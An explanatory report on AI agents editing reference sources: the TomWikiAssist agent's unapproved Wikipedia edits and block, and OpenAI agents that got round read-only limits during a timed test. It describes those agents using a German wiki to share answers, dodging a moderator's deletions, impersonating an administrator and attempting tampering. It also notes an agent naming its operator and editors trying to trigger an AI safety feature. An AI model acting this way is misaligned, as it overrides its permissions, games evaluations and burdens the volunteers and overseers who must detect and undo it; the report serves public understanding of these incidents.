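# AI agents that can edit Wikipedia, legal databases and research repositories: the risks of unauthorised edits

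## Who can write to encyclopaedias, legal databases and research repositories

Encyclopaedias, legal databases and research repositories are reference sources, whose records people consult and copy without checking each one. People have always made mistakes in them, and simple scripts have edited some of them for more than twenty years. In 2026 a newer kind of program, the AI agent, appeared among the contributors. Volunteers on English Wikipedia blocked an agent called TomWikiAssist in March, as 404 Media reported in *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. Agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, left edits on a small German wiki, DseWiki, and on sites of the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia. Korean Wikipedia adopted an AI translation tool, WikiVault, and Grokipedia offered an encyclopaedia written and edited by an AI model. Courts and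 research repositories kept finding references to cases and papers that do not exist. The question of who can write to these sources, and with whose permission, had mostly interested the people who run them, but it now had practical consequences for everyone who reads them.

### How an agent makes an edit

An AI agent is a program built on a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) that chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as searching, writing and saving a page, without a person approving each one. Its operator is the person or company that runs it and is responsible for what it does. A chatbot gives text to a person, who decides whether to paste it into a page, but an agent can edit the page itself if it has write access, the technical ability to add, change or delete records in a source that others read. An agent can have write access without having permission to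 use it, just as someone who finds a library's catalogue terminal logged in can change the catalogue without the library's permission.

Suppose an operator tells an agent to improve Wikipedia's articles on lighthouses. The agent needs an account, which the operator can set up in advance or the agent can try to register through the form that people use. When the agent requests a page, Wikipedia's software, MediaWiki, sends back the page's source text and a short code. The agent must return this code when it saves, so that the server can match the save to the session. The language model then drafts a new version, perhaps adding a paragraph about a new lamp in 1931 with a citation to a local history. At this point, other readers still see the old version.

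When an agent saves an edit to Wikipedia, the server automatically checks whether an administrator has blocked the account, whether the page is closed to accounts of its kind, whether someone else has changed the same passage in the meantime, and whether the text matches a pattern in a filter written by volunteers. It doesn't check whether the edit is factually correct. If the edit passes, the server stores it as a new version of the page, and readers normally see it within seconds. The page's public history lists the account, the time and a one-line summary, which the agent also wrote.

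Patrolling is the first step that requires a person. Volunteers check new edits and new pages, usually after publication. According to *TomWikiAssist*, an article in The Wikipedian, a publication about Wikipedia, patrollers review every newly created article. A change to an existing article is reviewed only if someone is watching that page or picks the edit out of the feed of recent changes. A patroller who objects to an edit can revert it, which restores an earlier version of the page and takes a click or two. The rejected text stays in the page history, and a copy that another website took before the revert stays wrong until that website fetches the page again.

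### Wikipedia's layers of permission

Anyone can edit most existing articles on English Wikipedia, even without registering. Creating an article directly requires an account that is at least four days old and has made ten edits. Newer contributors submit a draft and wait for a more experienced editor to approve it. Administrators, who are experienced volunteers chosen by the community, can protect pages that attract trouble. Depending on the level of protection, editing is limited to accounts with four days and ten edits, accounts with thirty days and five hundred edits, or administrators. On some pages, readers see a newcomer's edit only after a trusted person has accepted it. Administrators can also block an account, wholly or in part. In November 2026, Wikimedia's *Tech News 2026* (2026) announced a narrower block that stops an account from creating pages in chosen namespaces (the software's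 categories for articles, user pages, talk pages and so on) but still lets it edit existing pages there.

Nearly all of these layers depend on an account's age, edit count or past conduct. An agent can meet the lowest threshold by waiting four days and making ten minor edits. Only the bot policy separates people from programs, and it is much older than today's language models.

Bots, which are programs that edit automatically, have worked on Wikipedia since 2002. *Machines in the Margins* (Reeves and Simperl, 2025), a review of research on automated writing for Wikipedia, reports that bots make up to 16.5% of edits to the English edition. Most of these bots correct mistakes, link pages or do administrative chores, and comparatively few write content. Wikipedia's bot policy, as of May 2024, calls for caution with all bots because they can edit far faster than people, each of their edits gets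 less scrutiny, and a malfunction can cause severe disruption.

To get a bot approved, its operator files a public request that states precisely what the bot will do, how fast it will edit, and where the community has agreed that it wants the work done. The operator should be an editor in good standing with experience of similar tasks. Other editors comment, and a member of the Bot Approvals Group, whose members are technically skilled volunteers, typically allows a short supervised trial. The operator must then check the trial edits and repair any mistakes before the group approves or declines the task. If the group approves it, a bureaucrat (a volunteer who can assign user rights) gives the bot's account a "bot" flag. The account must be separate from the operator's own and recognisable as automated, and by custom it makes no more than twenty edits a minute unless the approval allows more.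 A completely new task usually needs a new request. Any administrator may block an account that runs automated tasks without approval, even if every edit was good.

A bot's operator is responsible for its edits and must repair any damage, and the bot's user page must prominently identify the operator's account. Scrutiny shifts to the period before a bot is flagged. The Wikimedia help page *Bot* explains that the recent changes feed hides flagged bots' edits by default, so the people who patrol it see those edits only if they choose to. This is sensible for a script that repeats one simple task, but it would be a poor arrangement for a program that decides for itself what to do next.

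The policy bars unsupervised bots from making "context-sensitive" changes, meaning changes that would normally need human attention, unless the operator can show that no false positives will arise or the community has agreed to let the task run unsupervised. Spelling correction counts as context-sensitive. In 2011, an editor complained on the policy's discussion page (*Bot policy/Archive 25*) about a bot that replaced the codes for Greek letters with the letters themselves. The change is harmless in a passage of Greek, but an isolated Greek letter can look just like a Latin one, and the bot could not tell the two situations apart. The later policy lists such replacements as an example of context-sensitive changes. Since swapping a single character can require human attention, an agent that writes paragraphs and chooses its own sources probably would not have won general approval, even before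 anyone wrote a rule about language models.

English Wikipedia's ban on text from language models applies to people as well as agents. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reported in March that editors had extended an earlier ban on generating whole new articles to cover text added to existing ones. Editors may still use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing. An agent that adds paragraphs to English Wikipedia without approval therefore breaks two rules, one on automated editing and one on generated text. In June, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales told AFP that the site does not trust AI enough to give it a direct role in editing (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). Each language edition makes its own rules. The Ukrainian edition adopted its own ban, which allows proofreading, checked translation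 and finding sources, and leaves final responsibility with the editor (UA.News, *Ukrainian Wikipedia has banned the creation and editing of articles using AI*).

Editors disagree about how well the bot policy fits agents. Some argue that the existing rule against bot-like editing covers agents whatever the technology. Others, The Wikipedian reports, answer that the rule was developed with speed and volume in mind, and that an agent can edit at a person's pace. The policy does seem to cover slow agents, since it applies to full automation at any speed. But the second group is right about enforcement, because nobody has a reason to ask whether an account with an ordinary name and six edits a day has bot approval.

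### Three ways in

Most wikis, like Wikipedia, publish edits first and check them later, and they make the technical ability to edit much easier to get than permission to do so. They differ in how many people check. Wikipedia has thousands of active volunteers, any of whom can correct an error as soon as they notice it. Fortune (2026) described DseWiki as a largely dormant programming wiki that, like Wikipedia, was open to community edits. Its host told Reuters that when agents filled it with their messages, the wiki's own operator had to clean it up, which took hours. Reverting an edit is quick on either site, but months may pass before anyone checks the dormant one.

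The public usually cannot edit legal databases. Subscribers to Westlaw or LexisNexis, the two large commercial services, can search and annotate the records but cannot alter them for anyone else. Judgments arrive from the courts, largely through automated feeds, and the publishers' editors add summaries and signals that show whether a later court has overruled a case. An agent therefore cannot edit these records without a publisher's or a court's credentials, but text it writes can still reach them through court filings. Lawyers in the United States federal courts file their briefs electronically, and a brief normally appears on the public docket (the court's running list of documents in a case) soon after they submit it. Court staff check the brief's form but do not usually look up the cases it cites, because the lawyer who signs it vouches for them. If a judge repeats a false citation from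 a brief in a judgment, the citation enters every database that receives the court's feed.

How a legal record is corrected depends on who wrote it. A publisher can correct its own summary within days of a complaint. Only the court can change the wording of a judgment, by issuing a corrected version or withdrawing the old one, and it will do so only after someone notices the error and tells the judge, which may take days or many months. A lawyer can file a corrected brief, but the faulty one usually stays on the docket.

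Research repositories fall between encyclopaedias and legal databases in how open they are. They hold papers, data sets and preprints (papers shared before peer review), which authors normally deposit themselves. On arXiv, the main repository for physics, mathematics and computer science, a first-time author may need an endorsement from an established one. Moderators then check that the paper is on topic and looks like scholarship, but they do not referee it. Zenodo, a general repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, lets registered users publish files almost immediately. Light screening was reasonable when it took weeks to write something that looked like a paper. An agent with an author's login can fill in the same forms, and its deposit will look like an ordinary one.

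A reader who finds an error in a deposited paper cannot fix it. The author can withdraw the paper or upload a new version, which may be public within a day or two, and staff can remove or flag a record in serious cases. Earlier versions generally stay available because other researchers may have cited them. Repositories are arguably the least protected against errors of these sources. Open wikis have weak controls on who can edit, but errors are corrected quickly. Legal databases are slower to correct errors but have strong controls on what gets in. Repositories screen papers only lightly and rely on the author to correct them.

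### Whose permission, and whose purpose

An edit is unauthorised if the site, the operator, or both did not permit it. An edit by an agent therefore falls into one of four cases, depending on whether the site permitted it and whether the operator did. The examples in the table are invented.

| | The site allowed the edit | The site did not allow the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The operator allowed the edit | A university library obtains approval for an agent that replaces dead links on a wiki with archived copies. The agent does that and nothing else. | A tourist office tells its agent to expand a wiki's articles about local villages. Nobody asks the wiki, which requires approval. |
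| The operator did not allow the edit | A museum has a wiki's approval to update visitor figures automatically. It tells its agent only to list outdated figures for a curator, but the agent saves the new figures itself. | A retailer asks an agent to compare prices. The agent stores its working notes on a disused page of a wiki that forbids unapproved bots. |

Only the top left-hand edit is authorised. Authorisation doesn't depend on accuracy. The tourist office's descriptions of villages could all be accurate and still be unauthorised, and the library's agent could link to the wrong archived page in an authorised edit.

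The sorting is useful mainly because it shows who can notice a problem. The wiki's editors can spot the tourist office's agent and write to the office, which can switch it off. They can hardly detect a problem with the museum's agent, because an approved account is doing approved work, so only the museum can tell that something has gone wrong. In the retailer's case, the editors see strange text from an unknown account and the retailer sees a finished price comparison, so neither knows everything the agent did.

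Real cases are harder to classify. TomWikiAssist seems to fit the tourist office example. According to the agent's blog, it had instructions to edit Wikipedia, and a post that Gizmodo quotes acknowledged that it had never filed for approval. OpenAI's agents look more like the retailer's. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) cites a Wikimedia executive's remark that OpenAI admits its agents behaved unpredictably. This suggests that nobody at OpenAI had asked for the edits, though outsiders cannot see the instructions. It can also be unclear whether the site has authorised an edit. English Wikipedia lets operators run a very small number of test edits without approval in a sandbox, a page set aside for practice. Almost all the edits that the Wikimedia Foundation traced to OpenAI were sandbox tests. The Foundation's *Des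 agents « voyous » d'OpenAI détectés dans des projets Wikimédia* (2026), the French version of its statement, still counts them as unauthorised bot activity, because policy allows bots that operators have disclosed and the community has approved, and nobody had sought approval for these.

An edit's purpose is a separate question from whether it was permitted. Vandalism is an edit meant to damage a page, and the vandal need not care how long it lasts. Vandals have sometimes used bots to do a lot of damage quickly. Deliberate manipulation is meant to make readers believe something, such as that a company is admired or that a rival is under investigation, so the person behind it wants the edit to look ordinary and survive. When an agent makes the edit, the purpose that matters in both cases is that of the person who instructed it.

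Much of the machine-written text on Wikipedia probably consists of good-faith errors, made by people who wanted the page to be right. In IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI*, Ellia Lebleu, a founding member of a volunteer project that removes such text, says that most submissions identified as AI-generated come from new editors. She also says that wholly invented references have become much rarer, while citations that don't support the sentence they follow are "extremely commonplace". A newcomer who trusts a fluent paragraph that cites a real book has made a good-faith error, and so has an operator who sends an agent to do the same.

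The last kind of editor is an agent that changes a page as a side effect of some other task, with no aim for the page itself. It has no close counterpart among human editors. Axios reported in *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) that agents that researchers believe to be OpenAI's used DseWiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test.

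## TomWikiAssist: an AI agent edits English Wikipedia without approval

TomWikiAssist was the Wikipedia account of an AI agent built on Anthropic's language model Claude. Bryan Jacobs, the chief technology officer of Covexent, which makes AI software for financial modelling, ran the agent as a personal assistant. It did research and scheduling for him through the messaging app Telegram, according to the index of its blog, *Tom’s Notes* (Tom, 2026). Jacobs told 404 Media that "a bunch of important stuff" was missing from Wikipedia and that he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding it, as Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) reports. Citing the same interview, Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that he told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting.

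The Wikipedian has given the fullest account of what the agent's Wikipedia pages show. The agent published its own version of what followed on its blog, and Jacobs gave his to 404 Media. Where these accounts conflict, the page histories are the most reliable source, because the server records them automatically and neither the agent nor Jacobs could alter them.

### The articles, the warning and the block

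The agent edited pages about AI safety and long-term forecasting and created several new articles. *The Interrogation* (Tom, 2026) names three that the agent chose itself: Long Bets, Constitutional AI and Scalable Oversight. Long Bets is a website where people wager on predictions that may take decades to settle. Constitutional AI is a way of training a language model with a written list of principles, and scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Anthropic developed constitutional AI and uses it to train Claude, the model behind the agent, so the agent was writing about how its own model was made. Wikipedia would expect an Anthropic employee writing that article to declare the connection.

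On 6 March, volunteers who review new articles recognised the prose as machine-written. An editor called SecretSpectre left a standard warning on the account's talk page that an edit looked like chatbot output and might contain invented citations. The agent replied that it was an AI agent and disclosed this on its user page. Tom (2026) conceded in *Being Flagged* that the disclosure should have been there from the start. An administrator with the username Chaotic Enby then blocked the account indefinitely for running a bot without approval. ForkLog's *AI Agent Protests Wikipedia Ban* (2026) identifies the administrator as Lebleu, a founder of the volunteer project that removes machine-written text.

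Wikipedia usually lets a blocked account post on its own talk page so that its owner can appeal. Less than a week after the block, Chaotic Enby used that page to ask what the account had been for. The agent answered at length a day later and gave the full name of the man it said was its operator. More questions followed, including whether Jacobs had told it to edit Wikipedia or it had decided to on its own.

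The agent then posted a complaint about the editors' conduct. It cited Wikipedia's civility rule because an editor had called it a "clanker", a mocking word for a robot. It also cited the rule against personal attacks because editors had asked who its operator was. Editors had also tried to stop the agent by posting a text string meant to trigger a safety feature in Claude, and the agent called this harassment in its complaint. The block kept the agent from filing at the noticeboard where administrators handle such complaints, so it asked any uninvolved editor to file for it. Instead, an administrator removed the agent's access to the talk page.

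After that, the agent could post only on other sites. In a blog post dated 12 March, *The Interrogation*, it accepted the block as fair but objected to the questioning. The Wikipedian pointed out that the post left out the complaint the agent had filed. The agent published a second post about the block a day later and also wrote about it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. 404 Media reported the story at the end of March and described the blog posts as angry, though much of their text is closer to self-criticism.

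### Where the accounts differ

Sources disagree on when the agent started editing. The Wikipedian and IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) both date its first edits to the first week of March, which would mean that patrollers caught it within days. Tom (2026), in *What the CrabbyRathbun Post Missed*, claimed to have been editing "for weeks" before the block, which would put the start in February. The blog's index includes an earlier post about a tag that a new-page reviewer had placed, so someone may have looked at the agent's work before 6 March. But the agent was publishing two or three posts a day at the time, so the tag may have come only a few days earlier. Early March is the better-supported date because The Wikipedian worked from Wikipedia's own pages.

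Accounts of the agent's speed also conflict. Tom wrote on a blog of "editing at scale", while The Wikipedian reports that the account kept to the pace and volume of a human editor. This matters more than the start date, because editors have used the case as an example of an agent too slow to be caught under the old rules. The log of the account's contributions could settle the question. The Wikipedian's report is better evidence than Tom's loose phrase, because its writer had looked at the pages.

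Jacobs and the agent gave different accounts of his supervision. According to the agent, he set a general direction, did not review edits before they went live, and learned of them when the editors did. Jacobs described something closer to a trial period. According to ForkLog, he let the agent work alone after its first few articles and stopped following it in detail. He had worried that it would make mistakes, and he found some of its articles quite strange. On both accounts, nobody read the later articles before they appeared on Wikipedia.

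In February, TomWikiAssist had written on its own blog about another agent, CrabbyRathbun, which had published an attack on a programmer who rejected its code. TomWikiAssist proposed a cooling-off period and human review before any significant action. Publishing an encyclopaedia article is surely a significant action, but the proposal evidently had no effect on how Jacobs ran the agent.

Tom wrote that it had known a bot account needed approval, and had used an ordinary account because it thought the requirement did not apply there. The post called this reading convenient, since it let the agent skip a slow procedure. The reading was also wrong, because Wikipedia's bot policy requires approval for automated editing under any kind of account. The post describes the error clearly but is weak evidence of what caused it, because a language model writing about an earlier decision produces a plausible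 explanation that need not match the computation behind the decision. Gizmodo reports that Jacobs also told 404 Media he "might have suggested" that the agent write about Wikipedia, so the posts cannot show how much the agent did on its own initiative.

### What was wrong with the edits

Chaotic Enby only had to establish that a program was editing without approval, which the agent had admitted, so the decision to block the account was quick. The block did not depend on errors in the articles and did not settle whether they were accurate. A block stops an account's future edits, but its past edits stay in place until someone checks them.

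Tom defended its accuracy by claiming that it confirmed the details of papers with arXiv and looked up each DOI (the permanent identifier of a published paper) in Crossref, a DOI registry. These checks would catch a paper that doesn't exist, but not a real paper that fails to support the sentence citing it. Tom said that it also compared its factual claims with their sources, but this check relied solely on the same language model that had written the claims. Tom also asserted in the post that SecretSpectre had not checked the agent's citations before leaving the warning, which it had no way of knowing.

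The agent admitted small errors: wrong field names in citation templates, wrong years, and poor judgement about whether a subject deserved an article. An editor found faulty citations in the Constitutional AI article, and by its own account the agent repaired them the same day. Even a small error such as a wrong year is a false statement that readers may copy.

The Wikipedian called the Long Bets article a competent summary that could pass a casual review but not an expert's. Editors have since turned the page into a redirect to another article. They usually do this when they think a subject doesn't need its own page, so the redirect isn't evidence that the text was false. Overall, the Wikipedian thought the account had caused far more drama on its talk page than damage to the encyclopaedia. Nothing in the published reports suggests that the agent invented sources.

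The clearest faults were procedural. The agent had no approval and disclosed that it was an AI only after a warning. Its new articles also broke a guideline, which the community had adopted on 24 November 2025, against using language models "to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The bot policy was the main rule against its edits to existing articles.

These procedural faults still shifted work to volunteers. Jacobs never had to check a batch of trial edits, so volunteers checked the text after it was published, at first without knowing that a program had written it.

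### The debate among editors

Editors had begun arguing about AI agents before they noticed TomWikiAssist. In mid-February, someone opened a thread on the Village Pump, Wikipedia's general discussion area, to ask what protection the site had against agents. By the time The Wikipedian described the thread in March, more than 36 people had left over 140 comments. One commenter called emerging AI capabilities an existential threat to Wikipedia and another wrote that its destruction had already begun, though others were calm.

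People who thought the rule against bot-like editing already covered agents could cite the block in support. Chaotic Enby didn't need a new rule to impose the block, and nobody had to decide whether an agent is fundamentally different from a script.

Those who thought the rule inadequate could point to how the agent was caught. A patroller had recognised the style of a new article, and the account's speed had not raised an alarm. The agent had also been creating articles, which is the most closely watched way to add content to Wikipedia. Judging by how patrolling works, an agent that added two sentences a day to neglected pages would avoid the review of new articles altogether.

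Some editors doubted that TomWikiAssist was an agent and suspected a hoax. One replied that it made no difference to how they should proceed, because a person posing as an agent would get the same treatment. The same editor was willing to bet that anyone in the thread could build an agent and have it edit undetected. The reply is persuasive on the decision to block, but less so on how worried to be, since a hoaxer has to write or paste every edit and needs to sleep. Lebleu told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and disrupt the site on a larger scale than a person could, even one helped by a language model.

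### Jacobs's objections

Jacobs called the response an overreaction. According to ForkLog, he didn't think it was terrible that editors wanted to block the agent, but he objected to the methods they used against it and to their attempts to identify him. He expected dealings with such agents to become normal soon and thought moderators would need more constructive ways to handle them. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* reports that he told Nieman Lab, a journalism publication, that he didn't see the big deal and that the community was burying its head in the sand.

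Tom wrote on its blog that Jacobs would not have stopped it from editing, because he thinks Wikipedia should judge an account by the quality of its edits. This view has some merit. Whether a date is correct doesn't depend on who typed it, and Wikipedia lets people edit under pseudonyms and without qualifications because others can judge the result.

Someone has to judge the edits, and a careful check of an article means opening each source and comparing it with the text, which may take a volunteer longer than the agent took to write it. If operators can publish first and leave volunteers to sort the good edits from the bad, the work falls on people who never agreed to the experiment. Jacobs is also poorly placed to argue for judging edits by their quality, because he had stopped looking closely at them himself.

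The operator's complaint about privacy is better founded. Wikipedia protects pseudonymous contributors, and he had apparently not chosen to publish his name there. But editors were asking for it because they were dealing with an automated account and had no operator to talk to.

### An agent that names its operator

Wikipedia strictly prohibits revealing an editor's real identity without consent, which its community calls outing. It was unclear how this rule applied when TomWikiAssist gave Jacobs's full name. The Wikipedian asked whether any human was responsible for the disclosure, and whether it mattered if the name was correct. Editors who repeated the name would be spreading personal information that Jacobs had not posted himself or, if it was wrong, blaming a stranger for a program he had nothing to do with. An agent can give a false name by mistake, and a dishonest operator could tell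 it to name a rival.

Editors tried to verify the name. According to Tom, one editor asked for Jacobs's accounts on LinkedIn and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, then emailed the Wikipedia account to ask whether Jacobs was reading. The agent declined the first request and did not answer the email. Jacobs later spoke to 404 Media as the agent's operator, so the name was right, but editors had no reliable way to know that when they first read it.

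An approved bot avoids this problem because its user page links to the operator's account. Through that account, editors can contact the operator and see their past conduct without needing a legal name. The only link between TomWikiAssist's account and a person was a statement by the agent.

Before the block, the agent promised on its user page, "I take responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing of all content I add." The promise was worth little because an operator can restart the same agent under another name in minutes, whereas an editor who breaks such a promise can lose a reputation built over years. The bot policy covers an agent whose operator sets a direction and lets it choose the articles, although Tom later argued that Wikipedia had no role for one. The operator is still responsible for the agent's choices, but editors had no confirmed operator to whom they could apply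 the policy.

### HermeneuticMind

On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent at the Administrators' Noticeboard. The account, HermeneuticMind, was adding machine-generated text to a range of articles and ignoring warnings. The Wikipedian reports that the account connected through residential proxies, which route traffic through household internet connections. This avoids Wikipedia's blocks on many addresses that belong to hosting companies. Blocking a household address can shut out the people who live there, and the proxy service supplies another address.

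HermeneuticMind did not disclose what it was, name an operator or file a complaint. It stopped editing, and an administrator blocked it. As a result, much less is known about it than about TomWikiAssist. A person pasting chatbot output into articles through a proxy could have left the same traces, so HermeneuticMind remains a suspected agent, whereas Jacobs has confirmed that he ran TomWikiAssist.

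According to ForkLog, Lebleu told 404 Media that editors had been very lucky that TomWikiAssist worked openly, because other agents have an interest in hiding to avoid a ban. TomWikiAssist disclosed that it was an AI agent and lost its account, so an operator who read about the case might conclude that an agent should hide what it is. Honest operators have always been able to disclose an agent by requesting approval before it edits anything, but an agent that writes articles is unlikely to be approved.

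### The rule of 20 March 2026

A day after the report on HermeneuticMind, the English Wikipedia community adopted a broader rule on machine-written text, which Chaotic Enby had proposed with help from the volunteer clean-up project. Editors had agreed that something had to change but rejected earlier proposals as too vague or too rigid, Chaotic Enby explained in Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026). By March opinion had shifted. *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026), a column in Wikipedia's community newspaper, quotes Chaotic Enby as saying that "holdouts of cautious optimism" had turned to "genuine worry".

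Maiberg reports in *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* that the vote was 40 to 2, which is consistent with Adair's description of a discussion among more than 40 editors. The exact count matters less than it would in an election, because Wikipedia settles such questions by weighing the arguments as well as the number of votes.

The agent did not break this rule, which came about two weeks after the agent was first warned. Some coverage confuses the order of events. Malwarebytes, for example, dates the rule to March 2025, which makes it look as if the agent ignored it. The case may have helped persuade editors to adopt the rule, but the November 2025 guideline and the February thread show that they were already moving towards it.

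The rule prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content", with two exceptions. Editors may use a model to copyedit their own text, provided that it adds no content, and to help translate an article from another language's Wikipedia into English. In both cases a person must review the result, and a translator must know both languages well enough to spot mistakes (Library Learning Space, 2026). Copyediting calls for caution because a model asked to tidy a sentence can change its meaning, so that the cited source no longer supports it.

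An agent working alone cannot meet either condition, because both require a person to read the text before it is saved. If Jacobs had read and approved every change, he would have been an editor using a writing tool, but the rule would still have barred him from publishing whole articles the tool generated.

Editors disagreed about whether the rule goes far enough. Hannah Clover, Wikimedian of the Year in 2024, told Adair she liked how simple and clear it is. David Lovett, a veteran editor who writes a newsletter about Wikipedia, liked its spirit but found it too lenient.

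The rule will probably be harder to enforce than it was to agree on. The finished page doesn't show whether a model polished a paragraph that a person wrote, which the rule allows, or wrote the paragraph itself, which it forbids. Patrollers have to judge from the prose and the sources, as they did on 6 March. The rule does give them a firmer basis for removing machine-written text from an existing article, and they no longer have to prove that an agent added it. But it applies only to article content on English Wikipedia. If an agent moves pages, reverts other people's edits or argues on talk pages, administrators still have to rely on the bot policy and the ordinary rules of conduct.

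## OpenAI's agents on DseWiki and the Wikimedia sites

As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, nobody told its agents to edit DseWiki or the Wikimedia Foundation's sites, whereas Bryan Jacobs told his agent to edit Wikipedia. OpenAI's agents were working on other tasks and used the wikis to leave notes, try out links or fetch data. They made thousands of edits to DseWiki, and one moderator could not keep up with the clean-up. Their few edits to the Wikimedia sites were hidden from ordinary readers, and most of the trouble there came from heavy traffic.

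### Six weeks on DseWiki

DseWiki (Deutsches Software Entwickler Wiki) had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

The agents that arrived in May 2026 were doing a web research test in several timed rounds. *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, explains that from the second round on, they had far less time to find an answer, and some received questions that other agents had already answered. An agent that could look up an earlier answer had a much better chance of finishing in time. The agents reportedly had permission only to read the web (Business Today, 2026), but they got round the limits on writing and used DseWiki to pass each other answers, links to sources and guesses about the next questions.

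Willison (2026) gives a timeline of the agents' activity in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. On 11 May, agents posted test links on the practice page of another wiki. They began leaving lists of links on DseWiki on 24 May. A moderator noticed on 2 June and removed what looked like spam. On 16 June the activity surged, and agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on a different topic on 1 and 2 July.

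According to Willison's dates, agents used the wiki for just under six weeks, although several news reports put it at two months. About three-quarters of the edits fell in a single week. The moderator therefore faced a small nuisance for three weeks before it became unmanageable almost overnight.

### Cleaning up by hand

Thirteen thousand edits in a week is an average of more than one a minute. dpa-AFX reports that the moderator was deleting pages by hand and could not keep up with the agents' new posts.

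The agents also responded to the deletions. The moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and on 19 June an agent posted a notice that a "deletion sweep appears active alphabetically" and told other agents where to find a backup page. Agents began making copies with titles that started with ZZZ, which the moderator would reach last. The order of deletion usually doesn't matter with ordinary spam programs, which repeat the same posts until someone blocks them.

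According to researchers who later studied the site, agents also created an account with a name almost identical to an administrator's and posted under it. This slowed the clean-up because administrators checking the page history could no longer trust a familiar name at a glance. Blocking accounts one by one would have achieved little. SiliconANGLE reports that the agents posted under more than 3,700 names, which works out at fewer than five posts per name.

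The researchers also found attempts to tamper with the site. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that this amounted to attempted hacking. OpenAI disputed his description, but they disagree mostly about what to call it. The moderator also had to deal with the posts filling up the site.

The moderator noticed the activity nine days after the first posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* claims that nobody noticed it until late August, which is unfair to the moderator. But the moderator had no easy way to find out where the posts came from, and nobody outside OpenAI is known to have understood them until researchers found the site almost three months later.

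### How many edits there were

Published counts of the edits differ. Seetharaman and Satter broke the story for Reuters on 4 September in *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, which reported more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki. SiliconANGLE, which drew on the researchers' published report, gives roughly 17,000 posts on DseWiki and about 18,000 in all, with the rest on other sites, including PublicTestWiki and the parody encyclopaedia Uncyclopedia.

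These figures are compatible because "more than 15,000" is only a minimum, but some reports have merged them. Both dpa-AFX and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, say that all 18,000 posts were on DseWiki, when some were on the other sites.

The researchers counted edits that they suspected agents had made, so the totals depend on their judgement. This probably makes little difference on DseWiki, because the site normally had two edits a year, leaving almost no other activity to mistake for the agents'. The number of agents is harder to determine, because an agent could post under several names or share a name with others. The totals also don't show how many pages the agents created, because each change to a page counts as a separate edit.

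Some records also give the wrong year for these events. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public database of AI incidents with summaries written by an AI system. One entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), dates the events to spring 2024. Another, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), dates their start to May 2023. Both are wrong, because the events took place in 2026. The database labels the summaries as AI-generated, but a reader who finds only one of the entries has little reason to doubt its date.

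### How researchers traced the agents to OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked the software repository Hugging Face in July, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd searched the web for other signs of agents acting without permission. They found DseWiki in late August. With two colleagues, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, they used the wiki's edit history to rebuild the pages the moderator had deleted, and published them.

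The most obvious clue was that about half the accounts had names that suggested a link with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". This is weak evidence, because anyone can choose such a name, and a moderator who saw it in June could reasonably have taken it for a joke. The accounts' behaviour was better evidence that they were agents. They posted faster than people can, and they concentrated on the kind of technical question that AI companies use to test their models. But this doesn't show which company was running them.

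The server logs show that about 98.5% of the edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a service that rents out computing power. OpenAI uses Azure, but so do many other companies. The most telling entries were visits from OpenAI's own network in San Francisco, which began on 21 June. SiliconANGLE reports that the visitor browsed the site as a person would and that the editing stopped the next day. The researchers inferred that OpenAI employees had found out about the agents and shut them down.

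This reading is sensible, though the burst of edits on 1 and 2 July doesn't quite fit it. Perhaps OpenAI stopped one group of agents and another started later. Without OpenAI's records, the case would have remained strong but circumstantial. It also relied on the wiki's server logs being public, and many sites don't publish theirs.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI first said it could not comment on a report it had not seen. A spokesperson said that Reuters and the researchers had refused to share it before publication. On 5 September, the day after publication, the company confirmed on X that its agents had been responsible. It did not address the details, such as the copying of an administrator's name.

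The company described the "wiki incident" as a case of misalignment, in which an AI system does something its developers did not intend. It said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question and reported it in research publications, whereas it had publicly disclosed the attack on Hugging Face as a security incident. It promised that in the following weeks it would publish a framework for reporting such cases, and said it was still notifying others its models had affected less significantly.

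The distinction between research and security makes no difference to a moderator with thousands of pages to delete, though it may make sense inside OpenAI, where different teams handle the two. If OpenAI had posted a short notice on DseWiki in June, the moderator would at least have known what the posts were and whom to contact.

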